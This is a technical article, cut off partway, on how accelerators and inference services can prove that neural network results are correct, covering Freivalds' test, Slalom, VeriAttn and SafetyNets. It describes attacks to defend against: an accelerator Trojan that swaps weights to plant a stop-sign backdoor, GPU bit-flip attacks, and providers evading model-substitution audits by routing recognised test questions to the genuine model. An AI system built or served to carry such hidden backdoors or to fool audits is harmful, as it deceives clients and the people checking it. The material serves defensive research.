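# Verifiable hardware for neural networks: can an accelerator prove that it computed what it was asked to?

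## What has to be proved, to whom, and what can go wrong

Verifiable hardware for neural networks returns, with each result, evidence that it computed what its user asked for. A neural network is a long numerical formula whose constants, called weights, are set by training on data. Large models have billions of weights and run on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that do large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Very few users make these chips, and many don't own one. They send an input to a machine that another party designed, manufactured or operates, and they get back a label or a paragraph of text that often looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

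A user can check a result by redoing the computation on a trusted machine, but a user who could do this every time would have little need for the untrusted one. Evidence that the untrusted machine computed correctly is therefore only useful if checking it takes less work than computing the answer.

### Two situations

In the first situation, a client sends an input to a remote server and receives the output. For example, a company rents out a language model over the internet, and the client picks the model by name and pays by the amount of text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the client's problem formally as working out whether the model actually running gives the same distribution of outputs as the advertised model on every prompt. The client has little evidence to work with. Of eleven services that Cai and colleagues tabulated in March 2025,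 four returned text with no token probabilities (the numbers from which a language model picks each next piece of text).

In the second situation, a designer receives a chip from an outside foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and pairs it with a small checker that the designer trusts. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) develops this arrangement for ASICs, which are chips built for one application. The designer could be a government or a chip company without its own factory. Advanced foundries are scarce. In 2016 Wahby and colleagues counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries, and had heard that only four would be able to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. A domestic foundry may be decades behind. India's technology at the time was 25 years older than the state of the art and about 100 million times worse on the product of chip area and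 energy. So the designer has the fast chip made abroad and the small checker made at home on old technology, and relies on a trusted integrator to join them. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the fast chip and the checker together use fewer resources than running the whole job on the old technology.

The designer's large advantage over the remote client is physical control of the hardware. Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the checker, perhaps on a separate power supply, and that the checker may need a kill switch in case the chip returns wrong answers or stops responding. A remote client can't arrange any of this. The weights may also be a trade secret, in which case the server's owner will want zero knowledge, meaning that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. This property matters much less when designers check their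 own chips, and Wahby and colleagues did without it.

### The exact claim

In both situations the evidence has to support one statement:

$$y = F(W, x)$$

Here x is the input, W is the set of weights that both sides agreed on, and y is the output. F is the network's architecture and all its arithmetic rules, including rounding. Language models usually generate text by sampling each next piece at random from computed probabilities, so for them either x includes the random numbers or y is the probabilities rather than the text.

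A dishonest or broken machine can change any term in this equation. It can use other weights, alter the input (say, by adding an instruction that the client never wrote), or change F by skipping a layer or using coarser arithmetic. It can also run everything as agreed and then return a different y. Evidence that leaves any of these unchecked is much weaker than it looks. For instance, a server could prove that y came from *some* network of the right shape even if it had filled that network with random weights or weights that need little computation.

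Whether the equation holds does not depend on the model's accuracy. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, then "dog" is the correct y, and a sound proof will confirm it.

The equation concerns one run of one physical chip, not the chip's design. Wahby and colleagues point out that design verification checks before manufacture that a circuit meets its specification, and assumes that the factory will build the circuit faithfully. A chip with a design error can still satisfy the equation on most inputs, and tampering with the silicon can make a correctly designed chip violate it.

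Privacy is separate as well. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, divide the security of accelerators into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the equation is purely a matter of integrity. A chip could return the right y with impeccable evidence while its power consumption gives away the client's input to anyone with a probe. (Availability falls outside too. No proof can force a server to answer.)

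### Terms for the computation and the evidence

Most of the work in F is matrix products. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you pair each row of the first with each column of the second, and for each pair you multiply the corresponding entries and add the results. For example, the row (2, −1) and the column (3, 4) give 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts six matrix products in each attention block of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and two large ones in the feed-forward network that follows it.

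Quantization replaces a network's fractional numbers with whole numbers of a few bits each, plus a scale factor for converting back. With a scale factor of 1/128, the weight 0.414 becomes 53. This saves memory and circuitry but shifts the outputs slightly, so a quantized network is, strictly speaking, a different function from the original.

A finite field here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Proofs use arithmetic in such a field, where every step is exact, and quantized networks fit into it well. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 4,096 such products lies between about −67 million and 67 million, and any prime above roughly 134 million is large enough that no two possible sums wrap to the same value.

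The prover is the untrusted chip or server that computes y and supplies the evidence. The verifier is the trusted party or device that checks the evidence, ideally with less work than redoing the computation. In the foundry case, the verifier is the small home-made checker, and for a remote service it might be a program on the client's laptop.

Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct result from an honest prover. The soundness error is the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a wrong one. If a client secretly recomputes one answer in ten, chosen at random, a single wrong answer gets through with probability 0.9, which is far too high a soundness error. In the proofs that Wahby and colleagues use, the error is at most a modest number divided by the size of the field, so a large prime makes it negligible. This probability is over the verifier's own random choices,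 so the bound, unlike a low average failure rate, holds even against a prover that picks the worst possible moment to cheat.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a large piece of data so that nobody can change it later. A provider might publish a commitment to its weights once, and each later proof would show that y came from the committed weights. The client still needs a reason to believe that the commitment is to the right model's weights, such as the model's developer having published the same value.

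A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to shield code and data from the machine's owner and from other software. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the code it has loaded. NVIDIA's H100 GPU offers both, with a root of trust built into the chip, according to *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues. Signing a statement takes far less computation than producing a mathematical proof, but the client has to trust the chip's maker and the strength of the shielding, which attackers have tested.

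### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. To put one in a neural network accelerator, an attacker usually has to alter the chip before the network that will run on it exists. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a Trojan whose circuitry can store, locate and swap weights but holds no replacement weights when the chip leaves the factory.

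Once the chip is in use, such as in a car, the attacker obtains the network and searches for the smallest change to its weights that plants a backdoor. The attacker then loads the changed weights into the chip, perhaps through a remote update or at a workshop. In the demonstration, on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, the Trojan replaced 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total, as they streamed into the chip. The network then classified a stop sign with a certain pattern on it as a right-of-way sign, but classified images without the pattern as usual. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

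The chip computes F(W′, x), while everyone outside it holds W. A cryptographic check of the model file passes because the file is intact. Standard searches for backdoors in the weights also find nothing, because the backdoor exists only inside the accelerator.

This was a research demonstration, and the attack is hard to carry out because it requires access to the supply chain and, later, to the device in the field. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could manage it. They note that one party could alter the chip and another prepare the backdoor, without either knowing the details of the other's work.

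### Induced faults

An attacker can also disturb a correctly built chip while it runs. Lee and colleagues list glitches in the power supply or clock, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, most of which require physical access. Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, doesn't require it. A program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row.

*GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The attack cut the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. SecurityWeek reported that one flipped bit took an image classifier from 80% accuracy to 0.1%, which is about the accuracy of random guessing among the thousand categories of the usual ImageNet test. A single bit can do this much damage because, in the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, and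 every later layer then works with the result.

NVIDIA confirmed the finding and pointed its customers to error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. *GPUThor* (2026) reviews four earlier GPU attacks of this kind, all of which produced only tens of bit flips per memory bank, few enough for error correction to handle. It then introduces less regular access patterns aimed at GPUs that have error correction switched on. Error correction may therefore not stop newer attacks, and a client cannot tell from an output whether it worked.

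### Silent data corruption

The same equation can fail without an attacker, when hardware returns a wrong number and raises no alarm. This is called silent data corruption. It's very rare on one chip, and the best figures come from companies that train language models on thousands of chips at once.

Lei and colleagues ran a detector over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and confirmed 18 incidents, which they traced to 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. They replayed a single matrix product about 920,000 times on one of the faulty GPUs. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰. When the GPU went wrong, it returned a number near zero, a large number of the opposite sign, or infinity.

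*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second ByteDance study, examined 23 defective GPUs. Some produced an error on every replay of the workload that had exposed them, others on about one replay in a hundred million. Many failed only on particular data. Error-correcting memory did not help, because the faults were in the arithmetic circuits. Zheng and colleagues also cite Google's experience of one silent data corruption event every week or two in its own clusters, which is close to the rate that Lei and colleagues' figures imply.

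Meta's numbers are harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues report that Meta attributed about 1.4% of hardware failures in a run on 16,000 GPUs to silent corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the unexpected ones, for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, but that category also includes other numerical errors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's training on AMD chips, reports that the problem grows with the size of the cluster. Meta's own check uses a vote among the GPUs in a machine to remove the one that disagrees with all the others. It catches more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's tool.

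These counts include only what the companies noticed, so the true rates are probably higher. They also all come from training, where engineers watch a loss curve (a running measure of the model's errors) that sometimes jumps when a chip malfunctions. Engineers have no such curve to watch when a chip is answering a client's questions.

### Model substitution

The most likely failure for a remote client is model substitution, in which the provider serves a smaller, more compressed or otherwise different model than the one it promised. The provider has a commercial motive, because smaller models and lower-precision arithmetic cost less to run and the client still pays for the promised model.

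The most striking evidence comes from "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They bought access from three popular ones and applied a fingerprinting method, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested (each a single model served by one provider), 11 failed. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On six test endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, the method raised false alarms in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. A 3% false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints on average, so most of the failures are probably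 real, although six test endpoints are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

The performance results were harder to interpret. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers, yet the fingerprint at all three matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Something had clearly changed, but the evidence doesn't show what. Zhang and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as proof only that the services differ, and they treat even a fingerprint match to another model as support for substitution rather than proof of it.

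Ordinary hosting companies also serve outputs that differ from those of the model they advertise, possibly for innocent reasons. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises a mid-2024 audit of nine providers of Meta's open Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints produced outputs with a different distribution from the reference weights. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, and compared the resulting distributions, all for about $34. In 34 cases two providers served nominally the same model, and in ten of these the answers differed more than those of the most similar pairs of different models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was indistinguishable by this measure from an open Qwen model. Bruckner reports these as statistical deviations, not as fraud, because updated weights or disclosed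 quantization could explain them.

That caution seems right. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of the same model. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attributed the differences to quantization and low-level code. If nearly every pair is flagged, a flag is weak evidence of dishonesty. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of vendor: an honest one that runs the right weights on different software, one that quietly lowers the precision, and one that serves another model under a false name. The strict equation fails in all three cases unless the parties wrote the software differences into F, though a client will probably forgive the first and not the last.

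A provider can evade such audits in several ways. One is to change the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four open models from those of their quantized versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Another is to substitute a different model on only a fraction of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) notes can't be detected from any single response. Its test looks for answers that are unusual for the claimed model at every randomness setting. With a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints, it detected substitution on 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. That is respectable for a method that uses only text, but it assesses a provider's traffic as a whole, not individual responses.

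Finally, a provider can evade an audit by recognising the test questions. *Ventor-QTest* points out that a simple lookup defeats any audit confined to a fixed public set. The provider can send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. Fresh, ordinary-looking questions make this harder, and an audit can still show that a provider is cheating often. But it can't show that a particular answer was F(W, x), which is usually what the client wants to know.

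### Why factory tests and a second foundry are not enough

Even a designer who has the chip and can test it before anyone relies on it may miss a Trojan. A factory test feeds in a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, which finds many accidental defects. But a Trojan's designer chooses the trigger, and Lee and colleagues note that one which fires rarely enough will escape ordinary functional tests. If the trigger is one particular pattern of 64 bits, a tester that tried a billion patterns a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. No input at the factory can set off the Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, because it does not yet hold any replacement weights.

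One can look for the Trojan's extra circuitry instead of its effects, usually by comparing the suspect chip with a clean one. But no clean chip exists if the accelerator's designer, or a supplier of one of its parts, inserted the Trojan. Formal verification of the design can't be relied on either, because the malicious party would have to carry it out. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that only reverse engineering of the circuit remains, which is hard on a chip with billions of transistors. It is harder still if a foundry tampers with only some of its chips, because finding one chip clean doesn't show that the others are.

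A chip that passes a test can also become faulty later. Of the defects that Zheng and colleagues studied, testing before deployment caught 25%, and another 40% appeared only after about a year of use, apparently because heavy computation wears the circuits. The two ByteDance teams report different detection rates for chips that are already faulty, though they may be describing different tests. Lei and colleagues say that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite finds about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60%. At either rate, many faulty chips pass, even though nobody designed them to evade the tests.

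Ordering the chip from two foundries and comparing the outputs should work well against unrelated manufacturing defects. Wahby and colleagues reject it for the adversarial case because the foundries might collude, which is a real possibility when there are so few of them. Even without collusion, if someone corrupted the design files before either foundry received them, both chips carry the same Trojan and agree on the same wrong answer. When the chips disagree, the designer learns that one of them is wrong but still needs a trusted processor to decide what to do. That processor could recheck everything, but then the designer is back to running the whole computation on slow hardware.

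*Verifiable Hardware*, a CPS-VO project page on chips that prove their own correctness, adds legal contracts to the existing remedies and calls both contracts and testing "unsatisfactory or unsound". The project proposes checking each result in the field instead of certifying the chip. Zebra, designed by Wahby and colleagues, and the later SafeTPU both work this way. The verifier doesn't need to know whether the chip contains a Trojan. While a Trojan is dormant, y is correct and the verifier accepts it. If the Trojan is triggered and changes y, the verifier rejects y, except with a probability no greater than the soundness error. That limit holds however rare the trigger is, and even if foundries collude. After a rejection, the designer has to get the correct answer from somewhere else.

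## Checking a matrix product without recomputing it

Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in F, so a check on them that needs little computation can cover most of the work. One long-established method adds checksums to the matrices, which catches many accidental faults. It fails against a chip designed to falsify results, but a small change that adds randomness to the check fixes this.

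### Fixed checksums

Take these two matrices and their product:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=WY=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by the row sums of Y, which are (11, 15), predicts the row sums of Z without computing Z. The predictions are 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93, and the rows of Z do add up to 41 and 93. Similarly, multiplying the column sums of W, which are (4, 6), by Y predicts that the column sums of Z are (62, 72). Each prediction multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is far less work than multiplying two large matrices.

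Suppose a fault turns the 22 into 23. The sums of the first row and the second column are now each 1 too large, so the wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 1 repairs it. Huang and Abraham introduced this method in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that can locate an error from row sums alone, using a second sum that counts column 1 once, column 2 twice and so on. With the same fault, the plain sum is off by 1 and the weighted sum by 2, and dividing the second error by the first gives the number of the faulty column. This works as long as each row contains at most one error. On Ascend AI chips, the fault-tolerant multiplication reduced performance by 11.98% on average.

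Many accelerators multiply matrices in a systolic array, which is a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. *RunSAFER* describes the usual arrangement, in which each unit holds one weight, inputs move from left to right, and running sums move down the columns. A broken unit therefore corrupts the output of its own column, while a corrupted input travels right and affects several neighbouring columns. Checksums can catch both kinds of error as the results leave the array. One design the paper reviews adds N units to an N-by-N array, plus a column of adders and comparators. A 256-by-256 array, which has 65,536 units, would need 256 more. The paper's own method makes the array compute checksums of the weights it holds, which takes three extra clock cycles whatever the array's size. In a model of a custom chip, this method found every fault that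 left a signal stuck at 0 or 1.

The two sums must match exactly when the matrices contain whole numbers. Floating-point arithmetic rounds, so the sums differ slightly even on a working chip, and the checker needs a tolerance. It misses faults smaller than that tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how many faults are missed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Row checksums caught 76% of single flips in the exponent bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest bits, with the tolerance set to raise about one false alarm per million correct products. Gao and colleagues, who adapt the tolerance to the numbers in each matrix, report catching every flip in the top five exponent bits. They also find that comparing the sums before the chip rounds its results to 16 bits allows a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller.

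Real faults may be harder to catch than injected ones. Khosla cites a 2025 test by Ma and colleagues on 15 production machines known to be unhealthy, in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them, even at 32-bit precision. The errors were apparently too small to distinguish from rounding error.

Deliberate cheating defeats the method even with exact arithmetic. Consider this false answer:

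$$Z'=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries are wrong, yet the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. In any matrix, adding 1 to two opposite corners of a rectangle of entries and subtracting 1 from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) explains that so many wrong answers pass because an n-by-n product has n² entries but only 2n sums to constrain them. A product with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries and 8,192 sums. The paper also shows that an accidental error can pass, with an example in which a memory fault swaps two columns and leaves every sum unchanged.

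Weighting entries by position before summing them doesn't help, because a cheat who knows the weighting can still choose changes that cancel. Adding 1, −2 and 1 to three neighbouring entries in a row changes neither the plain sum nor the weighted one. *RADAR* (2021), a defence against attackers who alter a network's stored weights, faces the same problem. It masks the network's weights before summing them and groups weights from scattered memory locations, so that an attacker can't easily tell which changes would cancel.

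### Freivalds' test

The remedy is to weight the sums at random, after the chip has committed itself to an answer. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in 1977, before Huang and Abraham's checksums. The verifier receives a claimed product Z, draws a random vector r, and accepts if

$$Zr = W(Yr)$$

The verifier first multiplies Y by r to get a vector, then multiplies W by that vector, so it never multiplies two matrices. A correct Z always passes, so the check has perfect completeness.

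With r = (3, 5), Yr is (45, 61) and W(Yr) is (167, 379). The correct Z also gives (167, 379). The false answer Z′ gives (165, 381), so the verifier rejects it. The row checksum is the same test with r = (1, 1), which the chip can predict.

To find the chance of missing an error, suppose the arithmetic is in a field of p elements and the verifier draws each entry of r uniformly from it. Let D = Z − WY be the table of errors. If Z is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say d in row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if Dr is zero in every row, so in row i it must be true that

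$$d\,r_j + (\text{the other entries of row } i \text{ times the other entries of } r) = 0$$

Once every entry of r except r_j is fixed, exactly one value of r_j solves this equation, because d is nonzero and a field allows division by any nonzero element. The verifier draws that value with probability 1/p. The other rows can only make acceptance less likely, so the soundness error is at most 1/p, regardless of how many entries are wrong or where they are.

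The false answer Z′ reaches this limit. Its errors are +1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and +1 in the second, so it passes only when the two entries of r are equal. This happens for p of the p² possible vectors, including the checksum vector (1, 1).

Freivalds' original version drew only 0s and 1s. By the same argument, at most one of the two possible values for r_j lets a wrong product pass, so the error probability is at most 1/2. Repeating a test k times with fresh vectors raises its error probability to the k-th power. With a 31-bit prime, a single test misses a wrong product less than once in a billion tries.

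The argument assumes D is fixed before the verifier draws r. A chip with access to r beforehand could tailor its errors to cancel, just as it can with fixed checksums. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which includes such a test, therefore binds the candidate result before deriving the secret random vectors.

The test takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications for n-by-n matrices, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The saving is smaller on real chips, because GPUs are much less efficient at multiplying a matrix by a thin one. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed products and tests on the same chips, using 32-bit arithmetic and ten repetitions of each test. On an NVIDIA H100, the test took 185% as long as the product at n = 1,024,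 8.1% as long at 4,096 and 0.48% as long at 32,768. These times were achieved by combining the ten random vectors into one thin matrix, and running them one after another took about seven times as long at the smaller sizes.

The saving also disappears if Y has only one column. The product is then a single matrix-vector multiplication, and the test needs another one just as large, as Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick*. Y normally has one column when a language model writes text for one user, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Doing part of the test in advance avoids this problem.

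### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018; presented at ICLR 2019) turned Freivalds' test into a working system for neural networks. It followed Wahby and colleagues in pairing a slow trusted chip with a fast untrusted one, and put both in one server. The trusted part was an Intel SGX TEE on a desktop processor, and the untrusted part was an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. The reason for using the GPU was its speed. It processed 900 images a second on MobileNet, a small image classifier, while the TEE processed 16.

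The TEE sends each linear layer, which is in effect a matrix product, to the GPU and checks the result with Freivalds' test. The test doesn't apply to non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the TEE computes those itself. They account for only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a large image classifier, when it runs on a single processor thread.

The weights don't change between images, so the TEE can prepare its tests in advance. It draws a secret vector s once and stores t = sW. When the GPU later returns z as the product of W and an input v, the TEE checks that

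$$s\cdot z = t\cdot v$$

For the matrix W above and s = (3, 5), t is (18, 26). If v is the first column of Y, (5, 7), then z should be (19, 43), and both sides come to 272. The check takes one multiplication for each number in v and z, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The TEE also does not need to hold the weights themselves. For VGG16, this cut the memory it needed from 550 MB to 36 MB, well within the 128 MB of protected memory that SGX offered.

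The TEE can reuse the secret s because the GPU never sees it. Tramèr and Boneh show that n checks with the same s raise the soundness error by a factor of at most n. But Merbaum and colleagues note that s leaks over repeated queries, so the TEE cannot reuse it indefinitely.

To keep the field arithmetic exact, Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256, rounds them to whole numbers and works modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. It checks every layer twice, with secret entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, which gives a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer. For a network of 50 layers, the chance that a wrong result from the GPU goes undetected is at most about 1 in 22 billion. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the networks tested. VGG16, for example, fell from 71.0% to 70.6% on ImageNet.

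Slalom can also hide the client's input from the GPU by blinding it. Before the input v arrives, the TEE draws a random mask m and computes u = Wm. It then sends v + m to the GPU, receives W(v + m), and subtracts u to get Wv. For example, the arithmetic could be modulo 7, with a single weight of 2, an input of 3 and a mask of 5. The TEE sends 3 + 5 = 1, the GPU returns 2·1 = 2, and the TEE subtracts u = 2·5 = 3 to get 6, which is 2·3. Since every mask is equally likely, the number sent to the GPU reveals nothing about the input.

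Each mask can be used only once, and preparing u takes a full matrix-vector product inside the TEE. Blinding therefore lets the TEE do this work when it is idle, but does not remove it. Merbaum and colleagues examined a later scheme, Slalom at the Carnival, that produces masks with less computation, and found that one version can leak information about the input.

| Network | Speedup with checking | Speedup with checking and blinding |
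|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet | 3.6× (6.4× for a modified version) | 4.1× (modified version) |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |

The speedups are relative to running the whole network inside the TEE. MobileNet gains least because it was designed to do little arithmetic per layer, so there is less to save. The blinded ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that did all the necessary operations but lacked properly constructed unblinding values.

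The VGG16 speedup seems to come from the method more than from SGX's small memory, which the network overflows. Tramèr and Boneh reran the comparison on the same processor outside SGX and still got speedups of 19.5× for VGG16 and 8.9× for MobileNet. Slalom remains much slower than the unprotected GPU, at about 58 images a second (3.6 times 16) against 900. The GPU's share of the work took at most a tenth of Slalom's running time, and the TEE's checks and encryption were the bottleneck.

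### VeriAttn

Newer TEEs can protect an entire virtual machine with far more memory than SGX allowed, but they are still slow. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that a GPU generated up to 800 tokens with a language model 10 to 27 times faster than Intel's TDX, one of these newer TEEs. Slalom's division of labour is therefore still attractive, but it is poorly suited to attention.

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares each query with the keys of the tokens so far to get a table of scores, takes the exponential of every score, and uses the results as weights for averaging the values. A prompt of 6,000 tokens produces a table of 36 million scores for each attention head, and models have many heads. With Slalom's method, the GPU would send every table to the TEE, which would compute the exponentials and send them back for the final product. Computing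 exponentials also takes far more work than replacing negative numbers with zero.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which is designed to avoid the round trip. The TEE sends the queries, keys and values to the GPU, which computes the scores, the exponentials and the weighted sums of values without stopping. The GPU returns the exponentials and the sums, and the TEE checks both and does the final division. The large table therefore crosses between the GPU and the TEE once instead of twice. VeriAttn also processes the table in pieces, so the TEE can check one piece while the GPU computes the next.

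Checking the exponentials requires a different trick, based on the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For each row of scores s₁, s₂, …, the GPU claims exponentials y₁, y₂, …. The TEE holds secret random whole numbers a₁, a₂, … and checks that

$$\log\left(y_1^{a_1}y_2^{a_2}\cdots\right) \approx a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + \cdots$$

The TEE can compute the right-hand side from a weighted sum of the keys without computing the individual scores, so the check also covers the matrix product that produced them. The secret numbers serve the same purpose as r in Freivalds' test. If they were all 1, a GPU could double one exponential and halve another without changing their product. The TEE computes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials.

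The exponentials are floating-point numbers, so the check on their product with the values can't use a finite field. VeriAttn uses the variant by Ji and colleagues, which draws the entries of r from a normal distribution and accepts differences up to a tolerance. With exact arithmetic, it would catch any wrong product with probability 1. With a tolerance, the bound on the chance of missing an error depends on the error's size. If the longest row of the error matrix has a length ten times the tolerance, one check misses the error at most 8% of the time, and ten independent checks all miss it about once in a hundred billion times. An error a tenth the size of the tolerance will almost always pass.

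While the model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that may outgrow the GPU's memory. VeriAttn leaves the overflow in the TEE's memory. The GPU computes attention over the entries it holds and a share of the overflow, and the TEE computes the rest and adds the two partial sums. Giving the GPU 40% to 60% of the overflow usually worked best, and was up to about 1.7 times faster than moving all of it to the GPU.

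Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on four models of 3 to 14 billion weights, using an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU. With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than a Slalom-style split and 3.14 to 5.19 times faster than running everything in the TEE. For 10,000 tokens of output, it was 3.86 to 5.42 times faster per token than the Slalom-style split and 2.21 to 3.15 times faster than the TEE alone. So for long outputs, the Slalom-style split was slower than using the TEE without the GPU.

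The long-output result depends on capping the GPU's cache at 2,000 tokens. A 96 GB GPU could hold much more than that for a single user of these models, so the cap better represents a crowded server. An uncrowded server would probably gain less.

Checking was much faster than recomputing. On Qwen3-14B with a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute them, and checking the weighted sums took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41. The checks caught all of the thousands of corrupted runs and rejected none of the clean ones. But the corruption was random, and changed entries by 1% of their value or by 0.01, whichever was larger. The experiments did not include an attacker who kept every change within the tolerance, which would be a much harder test.

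### What the checker still needs

All of these systems need a checker that the client trusts and that can keep a secret. In Slalom and VeriAttn, the checker is a TEE inside the server owner's machine, and Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can break its isolation. They also exclude side channels, such as timing, through which a TEE may leak data. Such leaks mainly threaten privacy, but here they can also affect correctness, because an owner who learned the secret vector could choose errors that the test misses.

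The checker also needs the actual matrices, or values that someone trustworthy computed from them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights isn't enough, because an auditor can't multiply a commitment by a random vector. A client could therefore run Freivalds' test directly on an open model, but not on one with private weights.

Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues for open models, does not need a TEE. The server returns the result of every matrix product, and the client's computer checks these results and computes the non-linear steps. To reduce the computation needed for the checks, the client uses a random vector that is mostly zeros. Such a vector would usually miss a single wrong entry, so the system first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions. If a fifth of the positions were wrong, a check of 100 random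 positions would miss the error about twice in ten billion tries. The coded weights are public and anyone can recompute them, so preparing them requires no secret. A laptop without a separate GPU received and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that the laptop could not have run itself.

The check also needs arithmetic that is either exact or has known error limits. Maverick rounds numbers to fit a 31-bit field and converts back to floating point between products, which changed a standard measure of prediction quality by at most 0.2%. Rounding is harder during training, where weights vary widely in size, and precomputed secrets go out of date as the weights change. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. The alternative is to keep floating point and accept that small errors will go undetected. When Veit corrupted single entries, Freivalds'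 test found none of the errors at half its tolerance and all of them at one and a half times its tolerance.

Finally, the checker has to receive the results of every layer. Slalom moved more than 50 MB between the TEE and the GPU to classify one image with VGG16. That transfer is tolerable inside one machine but slow over many internet connections, and Maverick's tests used a one-gigabit-per-second link. Other protocols, including ones based on sumcheck (an exchange that verifies a very large sum through a few random challenges), need much less communication but make the untrusted machine do considerably more work.

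## Proving a whole network layer by layer: SafetyNets

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) showed how a client can check a whole network without receiving the results of every layer. The server proves the output of a small neural network while sending only a few kilobytes about the layers in between. The proof works backwards from the output to the input, using the sumcheck protocol at every layer.

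### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. With it, a prover can convince a verifier of the value of a sum that has too many terms for the verifier to add up. The terms are the values of a polynomial g at every combination of 0s and 1s:

$$H=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_v\in\{0,1\}}g(x_1,\ldots,x_v)$$

With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms. The protocol takes 30 rounds, and each round removes one variable.

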